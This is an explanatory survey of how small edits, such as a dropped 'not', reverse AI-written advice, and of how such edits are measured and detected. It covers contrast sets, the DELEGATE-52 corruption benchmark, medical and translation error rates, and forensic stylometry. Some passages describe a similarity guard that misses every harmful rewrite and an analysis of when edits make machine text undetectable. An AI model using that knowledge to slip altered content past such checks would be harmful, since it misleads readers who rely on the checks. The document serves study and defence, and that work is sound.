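# Detecting small edits that reverse the meaning of AI-generated outputs

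## What is a small edit that reverses an output's intent?

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for summaries, translations, computer code and explanations of medical or legal matters, and then act on what they read. A very small edit to such a text can reverse its advice. If "not" drops out of "do not restart the server", a reader who trusts the text will restart the server, even though the rest of the answer is unchanged.

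*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) cites the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which held the airline liable because its chatbot had misstated its policy. Baral is mainly concerned with software that rewrites statutes and insurance clauses in plain language, where one lost qualifier may leave a reader uninsured.

### Surface form, intent and reversal

The surface form of a text is its words, their order and their layout, as distinct from its meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation that pairs each expression with the communicative intents a speaker can use it to evoke. They also argue that a model trained on form alone cannot learn this relation, which would leave an AI-written sentence with no intent behind it. We can study reversals without settling that dispute because, as they observe, people attribute intent to any message in a language they speak,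 even when its originator could not have had one. The intent of an output, then, is what it tells the reader to do or believe. For a program, Bender and Koller define meaning more simply as the function that maps inputs to outputs, so the intent of AI-written code is what the code does when it runs.

A reversal is a small edit that changes an output's instruction or claim to its opposite on the point that matters. The original and edited outputs form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in one small edit and therefore in meaning or correct label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) formalises this idea. Given a text x with the correct label y and a measure d of the distance between texts, a contrast set is a sample of texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, usually chosen so that the new correct label y′ differs from y. In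 one of the paper's pairs, the argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that schools should have uniforms "worn", but supports the claim when "worn" is changed to "banned".

Gardner and colleagues left d to expert judgement. They also warn against confusing contrast sets with adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters an input to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. A reversal changes the correct answer, and the danger is that a reader or a program will proceed as if the answer were still the same.

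Most minimal pairs in the research literature are not reversals. In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators inserted one error into each of 889 news summaries. One edit changed "homegrown players" to "foreign players", which reverses what two football clubs were looking for. Another raised the value of a drug haul from 105 to 250 million dollars, which makes the summary wrong but doesn't reverse its meaning. Results on such collections are therefore only indirect evidence about reversals.

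### Kinds of edit

| Kind of edit | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or dropped | The drug is safe. | The drug is not safe. |
| Antonym | Withhold the study drug. | Administer the study drug. |
| Quantifier | The policy covers all passengers. | The policy covers some passengers. |
| Comparison or threshold | Call a doctor if the reading is above 180. | Call a doctor if the reading is below 180. |
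| Swapped roles | The insurer must notify the driver. | The driver must notify the insurer. |
| Number or unit | Take 5 mg a day. | Take 5 g a day. |
| Exception | Keep taking the tablets unless a rash appears. | Keep taking the tablets if a rash appears. |
| Strength of obligation | The driver must report the accident. | The driver may report the accident. |
| Condition in code | `if balance >= price: approve()` | `if balance < price: approve()` |

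The negation pair comes from *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and the antonym pair comes from Frias's *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026). Baral's test set has 373 altered sentences from two Quebec statutes. It contains the French equivalents of all/some and must/may, along with insurer/insured, before/after and amounts multiplied by ten.

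Adding or removing a negation can reverse a sentence's meaning. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built a rule-based program that does both, for example changing "I have never been to Paris" to "I have been to Paris". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a negation marker is typically just one token, the unit of text a model processes and generates.

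In code, some operator swaps always reverse a condition, while others change its result only for some inputs. Replacing `>=` with `<` always gives the opposite true-or-false value, as *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) explains, whereas `>=` and `<=` still agree when the two values are equal. Replacing `and` with `or` changes the result only when exactly one of the two conditions is true. In mutation testing, software testers deliberately make small changes like these to see whether a program's tests fail. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) lists `==` to `!=`, `<` to `>=` and `and` to `or` among its standard mutations, and Pitest, a mutation-testing tool, includes "Negate Conditionals" in its default set.

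Changing a number reverses an output only if the new number would lead the reader to act differently. *NumPert* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checking, separates harmless number edits from harmful ones. Writing "12" as "twelve", or "1,025 dollars" as "about 1000 dollars", keeps a true claim true, but changing "25 percent" to "between 30 and 40 percent" makes it false. Even then, the effect can depend on the reader. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blood-pressure target that changes from below 130/80 to below 135/85. This reverses the advice for a patient at 132/82, who misses the first target but meets the second, but not for a patient at 150/95, who misses both.

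Softened obligations are harder to classify. "Should", "must" and "have to" all impose a duty but differ in force, as *The Deontic Gap* (2026) points out. Frias counts a change from "must" to "should" as breaking the meaning. Baral treats "must" to "may" as a reversal by definition, without having asked lawyers to rate the pairs. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered contracts, is stricter. Its labelling rules recognise a contradiction only where the edit removes or contradicts a core legal obligation, and call for a "no" in cases of minor weakening or doubt. Changing "must" to "may" can meet that standard because it removes the duty, but changing "must" to "should" probably doesn't.

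The size of an edit to an exception clause is a poor guide to whether the rule's meaning has changed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) breaks a rule's meaning into six parts: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default decision and the implied risk threshold. An editor can move an exception clause elsewhere in the same block without changing any of the six. Changing "unless" to "if" replaces only one word but reverses the instruction.

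For medical text, Farrow and colleagues adopt a usable test of "the point that matters": an error is clinically significant if it changes the patient's diagnosis or management. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, applied this test to 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. They judged the planted error clinically significant in 80.3% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs. Clinically trained people therefore disagree fairly often about whether an edit changes what the reader should do, even though these errors had already passed an automatic check for clinical relevance. Many of the errors, such as omissions and overconfident claims, are vaguer than a dropped "not", and four of the thirteen error types produced most of the disagreement.

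### A worked example

Deleting "not" from "The patient should not take ibuprofen with this medicine" reverses the advice but leaves a grammatical sentence. The other eight words stay in their original order. If the sentence were part of a 200-word reply, the edit would leave 199 words, or 99.5%, unchanged.

The paraphrase "Ibuprofen must be avoided while on this drug" gives the same advice as the original but shares only the words "ibuprofen" and "this" with it. The Jaccard index, a common measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. Compared with the original, the reversed sentence scores 8/9, or 0.89, and the paraphrase scores 2/15, or 0.13. A program that uses word overlap therefore ranks the reversed sentence as the closer match.

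Frias found the same pattern in a collection of short software and clinical instructions. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with their originals, while full rewrites that kept the meaning had an overlap of about 0.06. This is partly because writers can negate a sentence by inserting or swapping a word, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. Baral's legal edits were even closer to their originals, with a mean overlap of 0.93 and none below 0.75.

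The gap is not fixed, though. Frias worked with small collections, and in one of them the overlap scores of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, because a light copy-edit also keeps most of the words. Overlap sometimes ranks texts correctly, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell when. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) described this weakness in BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores for translations and summaries. Both count shared words and phrases, so they can rate a sentence with the opposite meaning highly and a true paraphrase poorly.

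Longer texts make the problem worse for more sophisticated software too. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Each model had to match a translation to one of two English texts, the original or a copy with one altered sentence. Some alterations were candidate reversals ("The doctor believes the treatment works" became "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works"), while others made a word vaguer, such as "bird" for "penguin". On one collection, accuracy fell by 16.0% from single sentences to paragraphs, although each paragraph had only one altered sentence.

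### Injected and model-generated edits

An injected edit is a change that a person or program makes after the model has produced the text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) made such changes to human-written *New York Times* articles. They deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" and added negations elsewhere, using a language model to pick plausible places. Farrow and colleagues came closer to the case of AI output by having one model answer medical questions and a second model plant a single error in each answer while otherwise preserving it.

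A model-generated edit is a change of meaning that the model itself introduces while writing or revising, without outside tampering. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of models that translate and simplify text, labels six outputs "semantic inversion." In the example it prints, a statement about amoxicillin for pneumonia became one about amoxicillin for urinary tract infection, which is not a strict reversal. Six cases are too few to show how often models reverse a meaning.

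There is better evidence that current models mishandle "not" when they read it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on paired questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. The share was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated their first answer more often when they were more confident in it. Misreading a negated question is a different error from dropping a "not" in a summary, but it makes the second error more plausible.

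An injected edit alters a correct output, which a checker may be able to recover. A model-generated edit may have no correct earlier version, in which case the checker can find the mistake only by using the source document or knowledge of the subject.

### What a checker has to compare against

A checker, whether a person or a program, can be in one of four situations:

- The checker holds the original output. A word-by-word comparison finds the missing "not" at once. The task gets harder if someone has also revised the text legitimately, because dozens of harmless differences may then surround the one that matters.
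- The checker holds the source document, say the leaflet from which a model wrote its advice on ibuprofen. The wording differs throughout, so the comparison has to run on meaning, for instance by testing for entailment, the relation in which, if one text is true, the other must be true as well.
- The checker knows only the request. "Can I take ibuprofen with this medicine?" fits either answer, so the checker needs to know some pharmacology. A request for a list of drugs to avoid helps more, because a recommendation to take ibuprofen would look out of place in the reply.
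- The checker holds only the text. Any clue must come from inside it. A later sentence about the risk of bleeding would clash with advice to take the drug, but if the reply gives no reasons there is nothing to clash with.

In the first two situations, the checker has a reference text, either an original output or a source document, to compare with the suspect one. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much a source helps. They built 646 pairs of medical answers that differ by roughly one word-level error, such as "with" instead of "without" head injuries. They scored detectors by macro F1, which averages performance on altered and unaltered answers and is about 50% for guessing. A strong language model reached 91% when it had the correct source passage. With only the question and the answer, no detector scored much above 60%. A wrong passage was worse than none, lowering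 the score to about 35%. Substituted terms and changed numbers make up 84% of these errors, so the figures are only a loose guide to reversals, but flipped negations were the hardest type to catch.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

A check's hit rate is the share of altered texts that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts that it flags or, for a check that works word by word, the share of unaltered positions. A rate per position can seem misleadingly small, since one false alarm per hundred words means an average of two in an unaltered 200-word reply. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both rates and on how rare reversals are.

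A detector can easily achieve a perfect false-alarm rate or a perfect hit rate if it ignores the other. Frias tested a guard from a working AI system that was supposed to flag any rewrite that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged 0 of 15 faithful rewrites, a perfect false-alarm rate, but also 0 of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, a hit rate of zero.

The guard raised an alarm only when a similarity score fell below 0.60, but every text in the test scored above 0.83, so it never raised one. No other cutoff would have separated the harmful rewrites, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, from the faithful ones, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Catching all 56 harmful rewrites would require a cutoff so high that it also flagged all 15 faithful ones. The change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, so any cutoff low enough to avoid flagging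 the faithful rewrites would miss it.

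## How do such reversals get into AI outputs?

Researchers have measured fairly well how much models damage the documents they edit, but they have seldom counted how much of that damage is reversals. They also have hardly any data on how often injected edits occur.

### Damage that builds up over a chain of edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when people let a model make a series of edits to a document without checking the results. They ran 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and distractor files on the same topic that are irrelevant to the tasks.

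Laban and colleagues needed a way to score thousands of edits without writing a correct answer for each, so they gave every task an inverse. In one accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. If s is the original and ŝ is the document that comes back, the score is sim(s, ŝ), which runs from 0 for nothing preserved to 1 for everything. Ten such round trips in a row make a chain of 20 interactions, and the score after k interactions is

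RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2}),

where ŝ_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips.

The function sim is a different program for each domain. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

Every model lost content as the chain grew. After 20 interactions, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9 out of 100), Claude 4.6 Opus (73.1) and GPT 5.4 (71.5), had lost about 25% on average. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains.

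These figures will soon be out of date. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5, so newer models probably lose less than a quarter of the content.

The conditions of work made a large difference to GPT 5.4:

| Condition | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
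| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The two rows on document size come from a separate experiment in five domains, without distractor files. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Distractor files also did little harm at first and more by the end. Scores kept falling past 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score dropped below 60 when Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100. Four GPT models finished about 20 points higher when they repeated a single task than when they switched between tasks.

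All four models tested with a basic set of tools did worse than they did without them, by 6 points on average, even though a model that can run code or search and replace need not retype the whole document. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much input, and they still wrote out many files by hand. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone only 45% of the time. A model that writes out a whole file must reproduce every sentence it was supposed to leave alone, and it can drop a "not" from any of them.

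Stronger models also make errors that are harder to notice. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content made up 70 to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, it made up only 22 to 27%, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. An owner may notice missing content because the document is shorter, but wrong content can leave the length unchanged.

DELEGATE-52 measures corruption in general and doesn't count reversals. Laban and colleagues sorted failures under 11 labels, including lost content, hallucination, arithmetic errors and reordering, but had no label for reversed meaning. The scoring may also give a reversal little weight. Suppose a recipe has ten steps, each worth 4% of the score, and the model changes "do not open the oven" to "open the oven" in one step. That reversal can lower the score by at most four points. About 80% of the total loss came from sudden failures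 that each lowered the score by ten points or more, and a single reversed sentence would rarely be among them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a document still gives the right instructions.

In May 2026, Microsoft Research published a clarification of the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. It says that the test doesn't measure overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction, and that its simple tool set-up doesn't represent commercial systems. *Further Notes* also says that verification loops and specialised tools can reduce the damage in such systems, but gives no figures. The 25% is therefore a result for long, unsupervised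 chains of edits, not the error rate of an ordinary request.

### Grammar fixes, rewrites and clinical summaries

A single request can change a text's meaning too, even when the user asks for almost nothing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked three models to revise the essays under five different instructions, one of which was to fix the grammar without changing the content. One student had written:

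> since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready

Claude Haiku's grammar edit turned this into:

> since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready

The model swapped the two sides of the comparison but kept the "not", so the reason now supports self-driving cars while the conclusion still opposes them. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, but only because the student had stated a conclusion right after the reason.

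It is unclear how common such swaps are. Abdulhai and colleagues used an embedding model to measure the distance between each essay and its revision. The models' revisions moved the essays much further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. But this distance can reflect a new tone or an added argument as easily as a reversal. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay along with the instruction, which may have led them to do more than fix the grammar.

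Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gave the model Gemma 4 31B a stricter instruction, to reword short passages while keeping every factual claim and qualification. Each passage already contained one planted change, such as "some" to "all" or "roughly" to "exactly", which the model had to copy unaltered. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them. "Possible" is a broad category here, and most shifts of this sort strengthen or weaken a claim without reversing it. Still, an explicit instruction to preserve the meaning wasn't enough to prevent such shifts.

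AI-generated medical summaries can reverse a fact outright. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23 to 25%, and one model once described a successful operation as unsuccessful. Errors about the side of the blocked vessel made up 44.74% of the hallucinations. Not all of these were necessarily swaps of "left" and "right", but such a swap would point a doctor to the wrong half of the brain.

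Other researchers have built checks for this kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer of clinical notes to flag errors such as a "flipped direction", where the note records a symptom as present although the patient denied it. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) illustrates its negation check with a summary stating that doctors had not prescribed antibiotics, although the record shows three days of intravenous treatment.

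Broader measurements count such reversals as part of a general error rate. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that the original notes supported 90.3% of the facts in notes rephrased by a Llama model and 97.2% of those in notes rephrased by a Mistral model. The most common problem was a misreading of the clinical context, which could include a reversal but usually needn't.

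### Public cases

The clearest public example of such a reversal comes from a BBC study in February 2025, in which journalists reviewed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Nieman Lab reports that an answer from Google's Gemini was that the National Health Service (NHS) "advises people not to start vaping" and recommends that smokers use other methods to quit. As Press Gazette points out, the NHS does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit, so the answer reversed the official advice for those smokers.

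The British consumer organisation Which? found that Meta's assistant also advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking. In its survey, 19% of people said they always or often rely on AI for medical advice. That Gemini and Meta's assistant made the same error suggests a more systematic cause than a random slip. One plausible explanation is that warnings about vaping are common in the material the models draw on, and the exception for smokers is easy to lose. Neither investigation tested this.

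The BBC's reviewers found significant problems in 51% of the answers and factual errors in 19%. The vaping answer is one example, but those totals also include wrong dates and numbers, so they are of little use for estimating how often reversals occur.

### Edits made after the model has written

Text often passes through several people and programs between a model and its reader, and any of them can change it by accident or on purpose. Many applications commonly reach a model through a relay service, which forwards the request and returns the answer. For example, a study of Buddhist translations, discussed below, used one such service, OpenRouter, to reach all four of its models. A relay's users normally see only what it returns and have no separate copy from the model's developer.

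Reversals can also enter through shared documents. A colleague can revise an AI-written paragraph after someone has approved it, and the approval may stay attached to the new wording. An AI editor can also prepare a change to one version of a document while a colleague is working on the next. *RevGuard* (2026) addresses the second problem by tying permission for an edit to a particular version. If the document has changed in the meantime, the system checks whether the edit is still authorised.

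Increasingly, the intermediary is another model. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, may send an assistant model to read documents and then act on the assistant's report. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compared assistants as capable as the main agent with weaker ones when some of the stored documents were misleading. With an equally capable assistant, errors occurred in 0 of 180 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1 of 180 in OpenAI's Codex. With a weaker assistant, they rose to 20 and 44. The errors weren't necessarily reversals, but they show that a strong model can still give a wrong answer when a weaker one has summarised the evidence.

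Finally, people can drop a word when they copy AI outputs into emails, posts and reports. They often copy only a short quotation, usually without a link to the full answer. Assistants also misquote people. In the BBC study, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or didn't appear in the cited article.

Once a changed claim circulates, later writers tend to repeat it. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues, which found that 81% of news stories about health research overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had overstated it, compared with 18% when the release had not. Kaliutau worries that automatic approval could make this worse, because the next reader may see that a rewrite has passed a check and never see the original qualifier. A person who reviews only the finished draft doesn't see the original qualifier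 either.

Reversed advice directly harms whoever follows it, but readers tend to blame whoever's name is attached to it, who may not be responsible. A reader who sees an altered BBC quotation may blame the BBC, and one who receives an altered chatbot answer will probably blame the chatbot's developer or the company that offers the service. That company could be liable, as Air Canada was, and would need a trustworthy record of the original answer to prove that an intermediary had changed it.

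The same uncertainty can protect a party that is at fault. If the original output is missing, a developer could blame a model's error on tampering, and the user would have little evidence to dispute this. Cryptographic signatures, or watermarks that survive tampering, might help settle some of these disputes.

### How often reversals occur

The most direct count of such reversals comes from translations of Buddhist scriptures in Pali. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, each translate 1,700 passages into English. They used an embedding model to measure how far each output was from three published human translations of the same passage. A panel of three AI judges then examined the 1,203 outputs that were furthest away.

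The panel found 169 major errors, meaning ones that would materially mislead a reader. Of these, 18 concerned negation or polarity and 22 who did what to whom. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, the tempter in Buddhist tradition, promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. In the AI translation, they threaten their father instead: "we will bind you with the snare of lust".

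Eighteen negation errors in 6,800 translations is a rate of 0.26%, or about one in 380. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a text of 100 passages would have a 23% chance of containing at least one. However, Grok 4.3 made 13 of the 18 errors, while the other three models together made five in 5,100 translations, or about one in 1,000. Adding the 22 errors of agent or role brings the overall rate to 0.59%, though some of those 22 may not be reversals.

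The true rate could well be higher. Metzger and colleagues selected outputs for judging by their distance from the human translations, and a translation that loses only a "not" may still be very close to them. Frias's similarity guard failed for the same reason. One author also checked 200 translations from below the cutoff and found three major errors. At that rate, the unjudged outputs would contain roughly 80 more major errors of unknown kinds. On a test set, the judges missed a third of the major errors that the author had identified, and a third of their "major" labels were wrong.

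Pali is a hard test because few people read it and its texts are often terse. Modern languages seem safer. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They report that the models almost always kept a sentence's negation, even though they are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The tests used single sentences, so the result may not hold for long documents.

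Mistranslations can also get into the tests researchers use to evaluate models. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Slovenian version of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, in which "without resolve" in a history question became "with decision". A model could then lose marks for giving the correct answer to the original question.

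Tests designed to expose trouble with negation produce much higher rates, which don't apply to everyday use. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) gave MedGemma, a medical model from Google, multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions where the X-ray showed the condition, the model chose the option that denied it in 270 of its 279 wrong answers. This result shows what kind of mistake the model usually makes on these questions, but it doesn't measure how often a written X-ray report would contain a reversal.

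No published study appears to have counted reversals in a representative sample of the summaries, rewrites and advice that people get from current assistants. Some fields lack even a general error rate. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had quantified hallucination. There seems to be no estimate for injected edits. Complaints and incident reports are unlikely to provide one, because a reader who never saw the original answer will usually report an altered answer as the model's mistake.

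## Can the wording alone show that a text was altered?

A checker who has only the suspect text can check whether its style matches the supposed author's and whether its statements are consistent. Style is good evidence of who wrote a whole document, but almost no evidence of whether someone changed a single word. A contradiction can reveal a one-word reversal, but only if another sentence depends on the changed word.

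### How linguists examine a disputed text

Morton, Chiang and Coulthard define forensic linguistics as the application of linguistics to criminal or legal problems in *Forensic Linguistics in the United Kingdom*. They trace the name to Jan Svartvik, a Swedish grammarian who used it in 1967 for an analysis of a disputed murder confession. Svartvik showed that the police had falsified parts of the confession.

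Linguists usually compare such a document with writing whose author they know, on the theory that everyone has an idiolect, a personal version of the language in which they favour certain words and combinations. In *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence*, Coulthard (2013) first asks whether the choices in the disputed text are compatible with each candidate's known writing. For the candidates who remain, he then rates how distinctive those choices are on a five-point scale. The task is manageable because most cases have fewer than a dozen candidates and many have only two, as Coulthard notes in *… and then …*, the written version of a 2005 lecture.

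Some methods count function words, the few hundred grammatical words such as "the", "if" and "of". Coulthard says these methods work well on long texts but not on a single short email. For short texts, linguists look mainly at content words, because writers have far more of them to choose from. This makes reversals harder to detect, since many depend on words every writer uses, such as "not", "if", "must" or "all".

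A break in style can also reveal that a passage came from another writer. Coulthard describes a story by a 12-year-old girl in which plain, misspelled sentences alternate with lines like "What is that glorious sound which so thrills the ear?" He searched the web for three unusual word pairs from the story, and the first thirteen results were all copies of a poem by W. H. Auden. The girl had borrowed whole lines, though, and a single inserted "not" is too short to have a recognizable style.

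### The Bentley statement

In November 1952, Derek Bentley, aged 19, and Christopher Craig, aged 16, climbed onto the roof of a warehouse in Croydon, south of London, to burgle it. Craig shot a policeman dead while Bentley was already under arrest. A jury convicted both of murder. Craig was too young to be executed, but Bentley was hanged in January 1953.

The case against Bentley depended partly on the word "the" in his statement, which contains the sentence "I did not know he was going to use the gun." The judge told the jury that "the gun", where Bentley could have said "a gun", implied that he already knew Craig was armed. Three officers swore that Bentley had dictated the statement without any questions from them, but Bentley said the police had asked him questions and written up his answers as a monologue.

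For the appeal, Coulthard looked for traces of police language in the statement. The most striking was the word "then":

| Text | Length in words | Uses of "then" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley's statement | 588 | 11 | 1 in 53 |
| Statements by three police officers | about 2,270 | 29 | 1 in 78 |
| Statements by three ordinary witnesses | about 930 | 1 | 1 in 930 |
| COBUILD collection of spoken English | about 1.5 million | 3,164 | about 1 in 500 |

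Word order supported the same conclusion. The phrase "I then" appears three times in Bentley's statement but only nine times in the whole COBUILD collection. It also appears nine times in a single police statement of 980 words. In court, Bentley put "then" before the subject, as most speakers do, saying "and then we came back up".

Coulthard also noticed negative sentences that didn't fit the story. People telling a story mostly report what happened, and they need some reason to mention what didn't. In the middle of the climb, the statement reads "Up to then Chris had not said anything", although Craig's silence is unconnected to anything before or after it. Most likely, an officer asked a question, Bentley answered no, and the officer wrote the exchange down as a sentence. The sentence about the gun is also out of place, because it comes before any mention of a shot. If an officer had asked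 about "the gun", both men would have known which gun he meant, and the phrase would not be evidence of what Bentley knew on the roof.

Lancaster University's *Case notes* (2018) points out that the comparison texts were tiny. Police may also have reworded the witness statements, and three officers may not write like the rest. The COBUILD figures help, but they describe speech in general, and people may well say "then" more often when recounting a series of events. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in July 1998 because the judge's summing-up was so prejudicial that it made the conviction unsafe, so the ruling is not a clear test of the linguistic evidence. Morton and colleagues say that linguistic evidence alone is unlikely to decide a case in a British court.

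Coulthard's counts are good evidence that police officers helped to word Bentley's statement, but they can't show who chose a particular word. They therefore don't establish Lancaster University's conclusion that the "the" in "the gun" was never Bentley's.

### Why one word is too little evidence

The same figures show why length matters. A statement of 588 words should contain about one "then" at the rate of ordinary speech, and seven or eight at the police rate. Bentley's has eleven, which fits the police rate far better. In a 50-word extract, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.6, so most extracts would contain no "then", whoever wrote them.

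Words can also provide stronger evidence together than separately. Twelve words and expressions, such as "clearly" and "more or less", linked a suspect to the 35,000-word manifesto of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American post for 17 years. A defence expert objected that anyone might use them. Coulthard reports that FBI analysts then searched the web and found about three million documents with at least one of the twelve, but only 69 with all of them, and all 69 were versions of the manifesto.

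Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, work out this growth mathematically for the question of whether a person or a particular language model wrote a text. Many detectors give each token a score φ, which is higher if the token looks more like the model's work in its context, and then average the scores over all n tokens:

T = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ | sᵢ₋₁),

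where xᵢ is a token and sᵢ₋₁ is the text just before it. Li and colleagues suppose that each token has a probability ε of coming from some other source, such as a human editor. Below a certain limit on ε, which depends on how differently the model and people write, there is a test whose risk of missing the model's text shrinks exponentially as n grows, while its false-alarm rate also goes to zero. Above the limit, edits can make the model's text indistinguishable from a person's, and no test works reliably at any length.

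One changed word in a 200-word reply corresponds to an ε of about 0.005. The detector will normally still attribute the reply to the model, which is correct because the model wrote the other 199 words.

Li and colleagues also recommend clipping, which raises every score below a floor a to a, so that a few odd tokens can't outweigh the rest. When they replaced 20% of machine-written text with human passages at random positions, clipping raised the hit rate of one detector, Binoculars, by 27 percentage points at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Clipping helps a detector recognise machine-written text that has been edited by reducing the edits' effect on the result, which works against finding a single altered word.

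Bentley's statement is another example. It contains the word "not" nine times. If someone had deleted the "not" from the sentence about the gun, that sentence would read "I did know he was going to use the gun." The statement would be close to a confession, but it would still contain "not" eight times, and every count of "then" would be the same.

### A test on altered news articles

Stylometry uses computers to compare writing styles statistically. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues asked whether it could detect false statements as well as it detects machine authorship. They used Grover, a language model for news that comes with a classifier for detecting machine-written articles, and retrained the classifier on examples of each kind of text they wanted to detect.

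In their extension scenario, the researchers had Grover's text generator answer a question about a CNN article, then added the answer to the article. They discarded the 29% of answers that were nonsensical and labelled the rest true or false by hand. Grover had written all the answers, so the classifier had to tell true ones from false ones without relying on differences in authorship.

The modification scenario used the *New York Times* articles with altered negations. Each article received m changes, half of them deletions and half insertions, so the total number of negations stayed the same. To place the insertions, a program sampled 100 positions and chose the ones where GPT-2, an early language model, gave the highest probability to a negation and the word after it.

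For comparison, Schuster and colleagues also tested the classifier on authorship alone by having it identify articles that GPT-2 had continued after the first 500 words.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles and ones with a single machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| True and false machine-written answers | 71% |
| Original articles and ones with ten changed negations (m = 10) | 65% |
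| Original articles and ones with six changed negations (m = 6) | 65% |
| Original articles and ones with two changed negations (m = 2) | 53% |

The classifier was barely better than guessing on articles with two changes, and it flagged only 47% of those with ten. The 71% for false answers overstates its performance, because the false answers tended to be longer. A simple classifier that used only length reached 56%, and Grover's accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words.

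People did better, though they had help. Schuster and colleagues highlighted the negations in articles where m was 2 and asked participants which articles were altered. They caught 59% of the altered articles and wrongly flagged 9% of the originals. Highlighting can draw attention to an added "not" but not to a deleted one, and ordinary readers don't get highlighting. Some of the misses may have been harmless, since the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that participants took for originals.

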